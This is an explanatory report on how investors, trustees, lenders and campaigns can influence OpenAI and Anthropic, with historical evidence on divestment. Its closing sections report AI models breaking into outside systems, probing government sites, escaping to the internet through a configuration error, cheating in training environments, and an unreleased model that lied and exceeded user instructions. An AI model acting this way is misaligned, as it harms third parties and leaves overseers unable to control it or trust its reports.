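The public comment period closed on 20 November. Ceres, a non-profit that organises investors on environmental issues, was among those urging the SEC to withdraw the plan. By 1 December the SEC had not taken a final vote. It could still do so before the 2027 meetings, but Webb and Gambetta report that a lawsuit could delay the change. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Alphabet's deadline for next year's proposals falls in late December, so its shareholders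 may have to file proposals before they know whether the company must print them.

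## What say do investors have at OpenAI and Anthropic?

Outside shareholders have no more chance of outvoting the founders at Anthropic than at Alphabet or Meta, and at OpenAI they do not choose the board. The people who set up both companies wanted to prevent investors from forcing the companies to put profit first, but the same arrangements also prevent investors from forcing them to be more careful.

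Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November 2026, and they opened on Nasdaq at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the offering, about $16 billion, for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). But the whole offering was only about 5% of the company, which was valued at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders are mainly its non-profit foundation, Microsoft, investment firms and staff.

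### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
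| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes would usually not change the outcome, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together the founders own roughly a tenth of the company but have more than half the votes, and they would keep that majority even if they gave away nearly all their Class A shares.

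An outside campaign could win a vote if the founders disagreed. When a majority of them cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also lapses once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders would take longer to replace the directors they elect.

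Anthropic had to ask its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control before the listing, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The request probably gave outside investors their last good chance to demand something in return.

Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic but cannot vote their Class N shares. Shares they sell to an unaffiliated buyer generally convert to Class A and gain a vote, though still within the 49.9%. Amazon and Google's influence comes from supplying much of Anthropic's computing power and selling its models to their own cloud customers.

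### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors and can remove them. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 there were four trustees and one empty seat. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given their careers.

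*The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic wants the trustees to make sure its leaders have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. The company does not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

The trustees' powers in an emergency are less clear. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust could block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) found a narrower right in the company's charter. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the directors elected by the trust can try to stop them. Kevin Frazier,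 a law scholar at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement that managers defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

The trust had also left one of its four board seats empty since May, when a director resigned. As of early October, it therefore had only three of the six sitting directors, although it had the right to elect a majority of the board. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

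Anthropic's original design, published in 2023, let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Under the new structure, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees could therefore side with the trust if the founders wanted to weaken it, a formal power that staff at other labs do not seem to have. But they could also help the founders override trustees who had become too cautious, and many employees own shares that a cautious decision might make less valuable.

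### The OpenAI Foundation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the business. Former employees, charities and others asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to prevent this. Both officials had a say because state law protects charitable assets. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would stay in charge.

The restructuring went ahead that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of a new public benefit corporation and kept the power to appoint and remove all its directors. The attorneys general dropped their objections on several conditions:

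- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
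- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These conditions are stricter than anything won through a shareholder proposal on AI, and public officials can enforce them. Campaigners got this concession through state officials rather than investors.

The foundation is less independent than its legal powers suggest, because most of its directors also serve on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, as does the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release,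 so the committee has to intervene if it disagrees.

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, slightly more than the foundation did, though later funding rounds have probably reduced its share. It has no seat on the board, but it has the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products until 2032.

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before either company deployed them. In late 2022, Microsoft was in a hurry to use GPT-4 and tested an early version on some users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft admitted this in 2024 after first denying it.

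### What an ordinary shareholder can do

| Action | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Elect directors | Vote on three of seven, though the founders normally decide | No |
| Put a request on the ballot | Yes, after holding shares for at least a year, while Rule 14a-8 lasts | Not under Rule 14a-8 |
| Inspect records | Yes, for a proper purpose | Yes, for a proper purpose |
| Sue over the public purpose | With $2 million of shares | With 2% of all shares, about $25 billion |
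| Sue over misleading statements | Yes, and buyers in the offering need not prove intent | Yes, but they must usually prove intent or recklessness |

Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares on the first day of trading could file a proposal on 19 November 2027 at the earliest, which is probably too late for that year's annual meeting. Employees and early investors may qualify sooner.

Since 2025, Delaware law has mostly limited shareholders' inspections of company records to formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. Shareholders also need a reason connected to their investment. General worry about AI would not be enough, but credible evidence that directors had ignored a serious accident might be.

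A group of Anthropic shareholders could reach the $2 million threshold for a lawsuit over the public purpose with about 18,000 shares at the opening price, but the case would be very hard to win. Directors only have to balance profit, the interests of people the company affects and the stated purpose. A court will accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal interest in it, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board that released a risky model to keep up with rivals could probably meet that standard.

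Suing over misleading statements is more promising. If Anthropic's prospectus described careful safety tests that never took place, people who bought shares in the offering could claim their losses without proving that anybody meant to deceive them. But if the share price hadn't fallen, they would have little to claim, however dangerous the false statement was to everyone else.

### What a listing makes public

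A company selling shares to the public must disclose whatever could make them a bad investment, mainly because its directors and the banks that manage the sale can be liable for leaving out something important. Their lawyers would therefore rather disclose too much than too little.

On 10 November, nine days before trading began, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its prospectus that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The disclosure matters to anyone worried about losing control of AI, and also to investors, because it concerns how fast the product will improve.

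Securities law may not be the only reason for the disclosure. Five days earlier, METR had published its own estimate, based on access to internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Telling investors nothing after that would have been awkward. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public could not check the conclusion.

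A prospectus can also make risks sound milder than the company believes they are. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats aligning AI as a fairly routine problem, apparently to sound like a normal company.

After the listing, Anthropic has to keep publishing its accounts and updating its risk disclosures, but it need not report every safety incident. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule covers attacks on the company's own systems, so it might not apply if an Anthropic model broke into a small start-up's systems. The damage might also be too small to be material for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

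### Investors and lenders who need no vote

A large investor can withhold money until a private company accepts its terms. The best-known recent condition at a frontier lab concerned corporate structure, not safety. When SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish changes that many safety campaigners opposed.

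Some investors have refused to invest in a lab for political reasons, not because it was reckless. In February 2026 the venture capital firm 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, reportedly dropped a plan to invest in Anthropic, partly because the company supports AI regulation.

Anthropic has also turned investors away, reportedly ruling out Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. By July 2025 Amodei was telling staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this might enrich dictators, because it was hard to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. Qatar's sovereign fund invested that September. A lab that needs money badly enough to drop its own conditions on investment might also accept an investor's conditions, but these would promote safety only if the investor cared about it.

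**Lenders and underwriters.** A lender could require an outside safety audit in a loan agreement and treat a failed audit as a default. Such agreements are mostly private, so outsiders might not know about one. A lender's interest is also narrower than a campaigner's, because it wants the borrower to stay solvent and gains nothing extra from a slower, safer lab. Underwriters, the banks that sell a new issue of shares, have the most influence just before a listing. They have good reason to question a lab about accidents because they can be held liable themselves, but they can satisfy the law by having the lab disclose a danger rather than remove it.

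**Index and sovereign funds.** An index fund buys whatever is in its index, so it cannot avoid a company its managers consider dangerous. They can only raise concerns and vote, and at Anthropic the founders can outvote them. Norway's sovereign fund has more freedom because it can exclude companies on ethical grounds. Since 2023 it has also published what it expects of boards on AI. Its managers could ask Anthropic's directors how they would handle a dangerous model, and a public answer would be useful even without a vote.

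### Scrutiny or pressure to grow

Supporters of a listing can point to what Anthropic's prospectus disclosed. Outsiders did not have the company's audited accounts or the details of its founders' voting rights before October 2026. OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, and Aprill says it is "really hard to know" how well such a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

Opponents worry that a listed lab will have to keep growing to satisfy the market. After news that Anthropic's revenue had risen about 45% in the third quarter, prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by around 4%, according to Mowshowitz. Investors disappointed by 45% growth in three months would probably not welcome a long pause for safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected some investors to value the shares less because the company is a public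 benefit corporation.

The founders could ignore such investors, since nobody can vote them out. Their control is the best argument that the listing will do little harm. But Anthropic was under pressure to grow long before it listed, because it has promised to spend far more money on computing than it has. Rijo reported that $5 billion of spending on short-term computing led to an operating loss in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

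The listing probably adds the most pressure through employees. They can now check the value of their shares every day, so a researcher who argues for delaying a model may be asking colleagues to accept a loss they can calculate the same day.

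## Have divestment and investor campaigns changed other industries?

Investors who cannot outvote Anthropic's founders can still sell their shares. Divestment means selling, or refusing to hold, a company's shares or debt on moral or political grounds. Universities, churches and pension funds have tried it against apartheid, tobacco and fossil fuels. Their sales seem to have done listed companies very little financial damage, but the campaigns sometimes helped bring about laws and bank decisions that did more. Investors who kept their shares and pressed managers have won some changes, mostly modest ones.

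### How selling could hurt a company

When someone sells a share, the company loses no money, because the share passes to a new owner. The sale can hurt the company only indirectly. If enough people refuse to hold a stock, its price has to fall until others will buy more of it. Those buyers pay less for the same expected profits, so they expect a higher return. The company must then offer new investors that higher return too, which raises its cost of capital. Some projects that were barely worth funding no longer are, so the company grows more slowly.

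Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, accept this logic but estimate that the effect is tiny. Suppose 100 equally rich investors each own 27 shares in companies that some people object to and 73 shares in other companies. If two of them swap their 54 objectionable shares for others, the remaining 98 each have to take on only about half an objectionable share. A very small discount is enough to persuade them, because the two kinds of stock rise and fall almost together and the swap barely changes their risk.

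In slides on the same study, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) give a formula for how much more capital costs the targeted companies than the rest:

extra cost of capital ≈ P × D × S ÷ (1 − S) × (1 − ρ²)

P is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, about 6% a year. D is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's value (27%), and S is the share of investors' money that avoids them (2%). The correlation ρ measures how closely the two groups of stocks move together. It was 0.93, where 1 would mean they always moved in step.

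The calculated increase in the targeted companies' cost of capital is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. A company that raised $10 billion would have to earn its investors an extra $440,000 a year. If investors with a third of all invested money avoided the targeted companies, the increase would be 10.6 basis points, or $10.6 million a year for the same company. By this formula, investors with about 82% of the money would have to avoid these companies to raise their cost of capital by a full percentage point.

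Market prices are consistent with the estimate. When companies joined a leading index of socially responsible American shares between 2002 and 2021, their share prices rose by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance.

The calculation assumes that plenty of other investors are ready to buy. That is reasonable for a large listed company, but a private company with a few backers, or a borrower whose loans are about to fall due, may have no other source of funding. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites a review which found that divestment had little or no lasting effect on the prices of listed shares but could affect the cost of other kinds of finance.

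### South Africa

By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had divested over apartheid, South Africa's system of white rule, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. They mostly sold shares in Western companies that did business in South Africa, hoping the companies would leave and the government would end apartheid.

In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that new laws, shareholder pressure and companies' own withdrawals from South Africa had little discernible effect on the value of banks and corporations with operations there, because the country was too small a part of their business. The boycott also seems to have moved shares mainly to "more indifferent investors and countries", much as Berk and van Binsbergen would expect.

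This is good evidence that the universities did not make the companies poorer, but weaker evidence that they failed to influence them. If a company made very little of its profit in South Africa, leaving cost it little, and managers might leave just to be rid of the protests. General Motors sold its South African business to local managers in November 1986.

South Africa's government and firms were much more vulnerable to pressure from lenders than from shareholders. By 1985, 72% of the country's foreign debt was due within a year, so it needed banks to keep renewing their loans. The government declared a state of emergency that July, and within two weeks Chase Manhattan, a large New York bank, decided to stop lending. The rand lost 11.5% of its value in a few hours, according to The Press' *Bank opts out, rand falls* (1985). Other banks also refused to renew their loans, and South Africa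 froze repayments, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *S. Africa, Banks Agree on Interim Plan to End Debt Payment Freeze*.

Chase's ordinary commercial worries about a country in revolt probably mattered most, but campaigners had also made it more expensive to stay. New York City had just passed a divestment law that affected six of the ten leading American banks in South Africa, including Chase (Multinational Monitor, 1985). Another bank, Morgan Guaranty, stopped making new loans to the South African state, apparently in part because a city ordinance denied contracts to firms that dealt with that state (Los Angeles Times, *Another big bank barred loans to South Africa*).

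The banks did not keep up the pressure for long. In 1986 they reached an interim deal on the frozen debt, although Bishop Desmond Tutu and two other church leaders had urged them to refuse. Multinational Monitor (1988) explained that a later arrangement amounted to a three-year extension of the frozen loans. Banks could also convert them into ten-year loans on terms that suited the government.

The best argument that divestment mattered is that it helped bring about sanctions against South Africa. In 1986 the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and imposed partial sanctions, including a ban on new loans. South African History Online gives some of the credit to the previous year's mass protests, in which thousands of students demonstrated. Campus divestment was part of that movement, and universities that sold their shares gave legislators a respectable example to follow.

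The effect of the sanctions is disputed. The economist Philip Levy argues in *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999) that they did limited economic harm, came years before the political change and probably played a very small, mainly psychological part in it. He gives more weight to other causes, including the collapse of the communist bloc. Black South Africans' resistance had also made apartheid increasingly costly to maintain. Divestment probably helped to produce the sanctions, but that is weak evidence that it ended apartheid.

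### Fossil fuels

By 2023, campaigners against fossil fuels had listed about 1,600 institutions that had made some commitment to divest. The institutions' combined assets were more than $40 trillion, but that figure counts everything they own, not what they sold. Fossil fuel shares are usually a small part of a portfolio, and many of the commitments cover only coal or only some companies.

Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University studied the fossil fuel divestment campaign in 2013, when it was just beginning. They expected little direct effect on share prices, because other investors would buy what universities and pension funds sold. They thought stigma was the greater danger, because stigmatized companies could lose recruits, contracts and political protection. In almost every earlier divestment campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco and South Africa,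 restrictive laws had followed. The campaigns may not have caused those laws, since an industry unpopular enough to attract a divestment campaign is also likely to attract regulation.

Broccardo and colleagues suggest that selling shares might spread stigma better than voting does because it can attract news coverage more often. A shareholder vote makes the news at most twice, when it is announced and when the votes are counted, while a divestment campaign can make the news each time a famous institution joins.

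Researchers disagree about whether financing now costs polluting companies noticeably more. The clearest effects are on coal companies and come from banks. Daniel Green and Boris Vallée found that when banks adopted policies against financing coal, companies that had relied on those banks borrowed less and were more likely to close plants. Coal companies, like South Africa in 1985, could not easily find other lenders. Oil companies had less trouble, and the largest made record profits in 2022, a decade into the campaign.

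More expensive capital may not make a company cleaner. A firm that is short of money might keep an old plant running and put off replacing it.

### Private pressure from a large investor

Big shareholders can write to company managers, call them and meet them in private, and can use their votes if that fails. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied one large asset manager that did this on environmental, social and governance questions. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş 2015), which summarises the results, reports that the asset manager made 2,152 separate attempts to change something at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009.

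| | Environmental and social demands | Corporate governance demands | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,252 | 900 | 2,152 |
| Success rate | 13% | 24% | 18% |

Success took a year and a half on average, and usually two or three rounds of contact. It was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and could afford the change, and when other investors or campaigners joined in, especially on environmental and social questions.

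In the year after the first contact, shares in companies that made the requested change did 7.1% better than those of companies of similar size. Share prices did not react after failed attempts. This suggests the demands did not harm shareholders, but managers may have agreed to the changes that were good for business anyway and refused the others.

The victories varied a lot in substance. Yahoo made new commitments on human rights and online freedom after press attention to its conduct in China, while the manufacturer Illinois Tool Works only started publishing a social responsibility report. Both examples come from Cambridge Judge Business School's *'Less confrontational' investor engagement* (2015), which also reports the researchers' warning that this asset manager was unusually skilled. An 18% success rate is therefore probably higher than a small campaign group could expect.

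There is also some evidence of physical results. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study of individual plants in which companies cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after receiving proposals from environmental investors.

### Engine No. 1 and ExxonMobil

In May 2021 a new investment firm called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the oil company's 12-member board. The vote was binding, unlike a vote on a shareholder proposal for a report.

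Engine No. 1 wanted Exxon to prepare for a world that used less oil, but much of its argument was financial. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020 after years of expensive projects with poor returns, and Engine No. 1 complained that the board had too little experience of the energy business. Large pension funds supported the campaign, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three biggest index fund managers, each voted for at least some of its candidates. The campaign also benefited from growing shareholder support for environmental and social proposals. In the first half of 2021, 20% of these proposals at American companies won a majority, up from 3% in 2016.

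In January 2022, Exxon announced a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal excludes emissions from the fuel its customers burn, which make up most of the total. Exxon also increased its planned spending on carbon capture and other low-carbon projects, but in December 2025 it cut the planned amount from as much as $30 billion to about $20 billion.

ExxonMobil bought the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion and planned to pump considerably more oil and gas by 2030. In January 2024 it sued two investors to keep their climate proposal off its ballot, and they withdrew it. One of the two, Arjuna Capital, had also filed the AI proposal at Microsoft.

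The new directors may have improved Exxon's discipline over spending, and perhaps brought the climate target forward, but they did not turn the company away from oil. They held only a quarter of the board seats, and once oil prices recovered, the financial and environmental arguments no longer supported the same strategy. Engine No. 1 has changed too, announcing a venture with Chevron in January 2025 to build gas-fired power plants for AI data centres.

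### When voting does more than selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compare the two strategies in a mathematical model. Each company can avoid harming the public by paying for a cleaner technology, and society gains from the switch whenever the harm is greater than the cost. Some investors care at least slightly about other people's welfare.

The economists illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont. In 1984 it could have spent $19 million on incinerating a toxic substance that it was releasing into the Ohio River, and so avoided damage they put at $350 million. Someone with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have borne about 19 cents of that cost. Such a person would vote for incineration even if they cared very little about strangers. The Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million. It would have voted for incineration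 only if it valued a dollar of benefit to others at more than about one cent. (The example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision.)

Selling requires more of people, because investors who divest give up the higher returns on polluting companies, and less scrupulous investors buy the shares at a discount. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody in the model would divest unless some investors valued a dollar of harm to others at four cents or more. Even then, the other buyers would keep prices from falling far. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020) conclude in *Exit vs. Voice* that if 10% of investors divested, fewer than 10% of companies would become clean.

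Consumer boycotts work the same way in the model, since other customers buy more when the price falls. A boycott by workers is more promising if the company needs highly qualified people who are hard to replace, as AI companies do.

The case for voting generously assumes that shareholders get a binding vote, know both the harm and the cost, and weigh one against the other. It also assumes that most of them care at least a little about the public and that somebody pays to put the question on the ballot. If most investors are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing, while selling may achieve something. Above all, shareholders' votes must be able to change the outcome. Broccardo and colleagues say they cannot at Facebook, now Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls it, and expect founders who foresee shareholder pressure to give themselves extra votes in advance.

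### Founders and trustees in the model

In the model, the founders who control Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic resemble the Bronfmans. Anthropic's founders own roughly a tenth of the shares, so they would bear about a tenth of the cost of a safety measure. If the measure were a long delay to a new AI model, their part could be billions of dollars. To support it, they would have to care about the public far more than a small shareholder would.

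Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so they would lose nothing. On paper, that makes them better judges of such a trade-off than almost any investor, if they are well informed and willing to use their power. By contrast, the charitable budget of OpenAI's foundation depends on the value of its stake in the company.

Even if ordinary investors got a binding vote on AI, they might not vote to slow it down. One incinerator at DuPont would have cost a diversified shareholder pennies, but technology companies make up so much of the stock market that slowing all of them could noticeably shrink a pension. In the model, investors may vote against cleaning up every company they own at once, even when society would gain, if the combined loss is large enough for them to notice. Investors voting on AI would also have to estimate the harm, which is much harder for a future AI model than for a known poison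 in a river.

Founders' votes do not protect a company from investors who refuse to supply new money. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that a refusal matters when a project is profitable, because someone else will fund it. South Africa was an exception because many of its lenders became afraid at once, while most of its debt was falling due. An AI company that financed its data centres with short-term loans could be vulnerable in the same way, although a serious accident or a fall in revenue would be more likely than a divestment campaign to frighten its lenders.

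## Does pressure on one AI company slow development or help its rivals?

When investors sell shares in a company they object to, somebody else buys them. Similarly, customers and staff who leave an AI lab may move to another one. If they do, the campaign that persuaded them to leave may have hurt one company without slowing AI development.

### What the industry loses

Suppose a campaign costs one lab an amount x, in revenue or in staff, and a share d of it moves to rivals. The industry as a whole then loses only what does not move:

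industry's loss = x × (1 − d)

QuitGPT's organisers estimated that they caused 200,000 cancellations, costing OpenAI $48 million a year. They also encouraged people to switch to other chatbots. Nobody measured how many switched, but if nine in ten bought an equally expensive subscription elsewhere, d was 0.9 and the industry lost $4.8 million a year.

If 200,000 subscribers had instead joined Gary Marcus's boycott of all generative AI, and only one in ten had given in and paid a rival (d = 0.1), the industry would have lost $43.2 million. Fewer people would probably give up chatbots altogether than switch, but at that rate about 22,000 of them could take as much money out of the industry as 200,000 who mostly switched.

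The same reasoning applies to staff. If a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, d is 1, but d was 0 when Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, which does not build models.

The formula measures money and people but not the speed of development. A lab that gains on the leader may spend more to overtake it, and a leader that feels threatened may cut its safety testing, so development could speed up even as the industry's revenue falls. Development could also slow for a while if the weaker lab has to use what it gained to catch up.

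The company under pressure loses x whatever d is, so displacement is not much of a problem for a campaign that wants OpenAI to rewrite a contract. It may even help, because managers especially dislike losing customers to a competitor. But displacement is a serious problem for a campaign that wants to slow AI development as a whole.

### When switching raises standards

Displacement can do some good if the rival behaves better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and he thinks customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an interest in the claim because he is describing his own company's strategy, but the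 mechanism is plausible given how much labs pay for researchers.

A lab has a selfish reason to copy a rival's practice if the customers and recruits it would win or keep are worth more than the practice costs. Copying can win or keep them only if outsiders can see how the labs differ. People can compare published contract terms or exit agreements, but they can't easily tell which of two labs isolates an unreleased model more carefully.

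Customers who switch companies also reward whatever behavior they prefer. Users who moved to Claude in February rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, while the Pentagon gave work to rivals that accepted them.

A general slowdown is the hardest goal to achieve through this kind of pressure. A lab that slows down will eventually have a worse model than its competitors. Its supporters would then have to keep paying for an inferior product, and the danger would remain anyway if the other labs carried on. This is Olson's collective action problem again. When OpenAI withheld a model over safety in September, some users punished its restraint by promising to switch to Anthropic, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

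### What the labs paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work after their models broke into outside systems. Much of the slowed work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a high score.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face breach in July | Running its best models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied by project | Work resumed case by case under stricter controls |
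| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests | Internal and external tests resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed closed |
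| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 6 to 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |

The summer entries come from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The length of the September pause is uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts it at 11 days, but Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to pause to 25 September, six days before training resumed.

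None of these pauses kept a lab from working on stronger models for long. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had "critical" hacking abilities, and it held back parts of the work. Nolan reported that OpenAI started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no total. It estimated that monitoring alone requires extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored. OpenAI will need that extra computing for as long as the monitoring continues.

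Anthropic took some of its biggest steps before the summer's incidents, and no outside campaign seems to have asked for them. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because its staff could no longer check new ones fast enough. They found problems in over 10% of the environments, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

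### Why they paused

The incidents are the best-supported cause of the pause. OpenAI named the Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities as its reasons, and its safety policy required stronger safeguards for a model that dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that executives said the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. However, the company had stopped its riskiest work immediately after the breach. Both labs also suspected that flawed reinforcement learning had contributed to the misbehaviour, Fortune (2026) reported, so pausing that training was an obvious technical precaution.

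Staff probably had some influence on the pauses. Nolan attributes them partly to the growing concern among researchers that also produced *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) includes the view that more researchers would have left without a pause. That is speculation, but a lab that depends on people it can't easily replace would have to take that risk seriously.

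There is less evidence that the government played a part. The White House said OpenAI had voluntarily informed it about the Astra slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced the September pause hours after admitting that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, while lawmakers were calling for a slowdown, so embarrassment in Washington may have mattered. But President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a more direct cause, a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet.

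No customer is known to have demanded a pause. Commercial pressure mostly favoured carrying on, since both companies were preparing to list their shares and a model earns nothing until it is released. But another break-in could have spoiled a listing, so the companies also had a commercial reason to be cautious.

Anthropic at first insisted that it did not need to stop. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasts that position with the pauses Anthropic disclosed two weeks after OpenAI's. OpenAI's example may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit the pauses, but Anthropic's own incidents are enough to explain why it paused.

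### The decision to scrap Astra 6.1

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model's main selling point was going to be that it worked better without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A tendency to lie and exceed instructions is especially dangerous in a model that people leave unsupervised.

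An agent that misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the model as well as a safety one. The timing was still bad for OpenAI, because the announcement came the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson expected cynics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes that explanation less likely.

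OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. It also kept selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute reported the same day that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should make such decisions, because a competitor with the same test results might release its model anyway.

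### Rules that bind everyone

Chief executives often respond to pressure by asking for rules that would apply to all their competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, even though all would be better off cooperating. OpenAI's pause shows that a lab can stop alone for a couple of weeks, but stopping for a year would be far more expensive.

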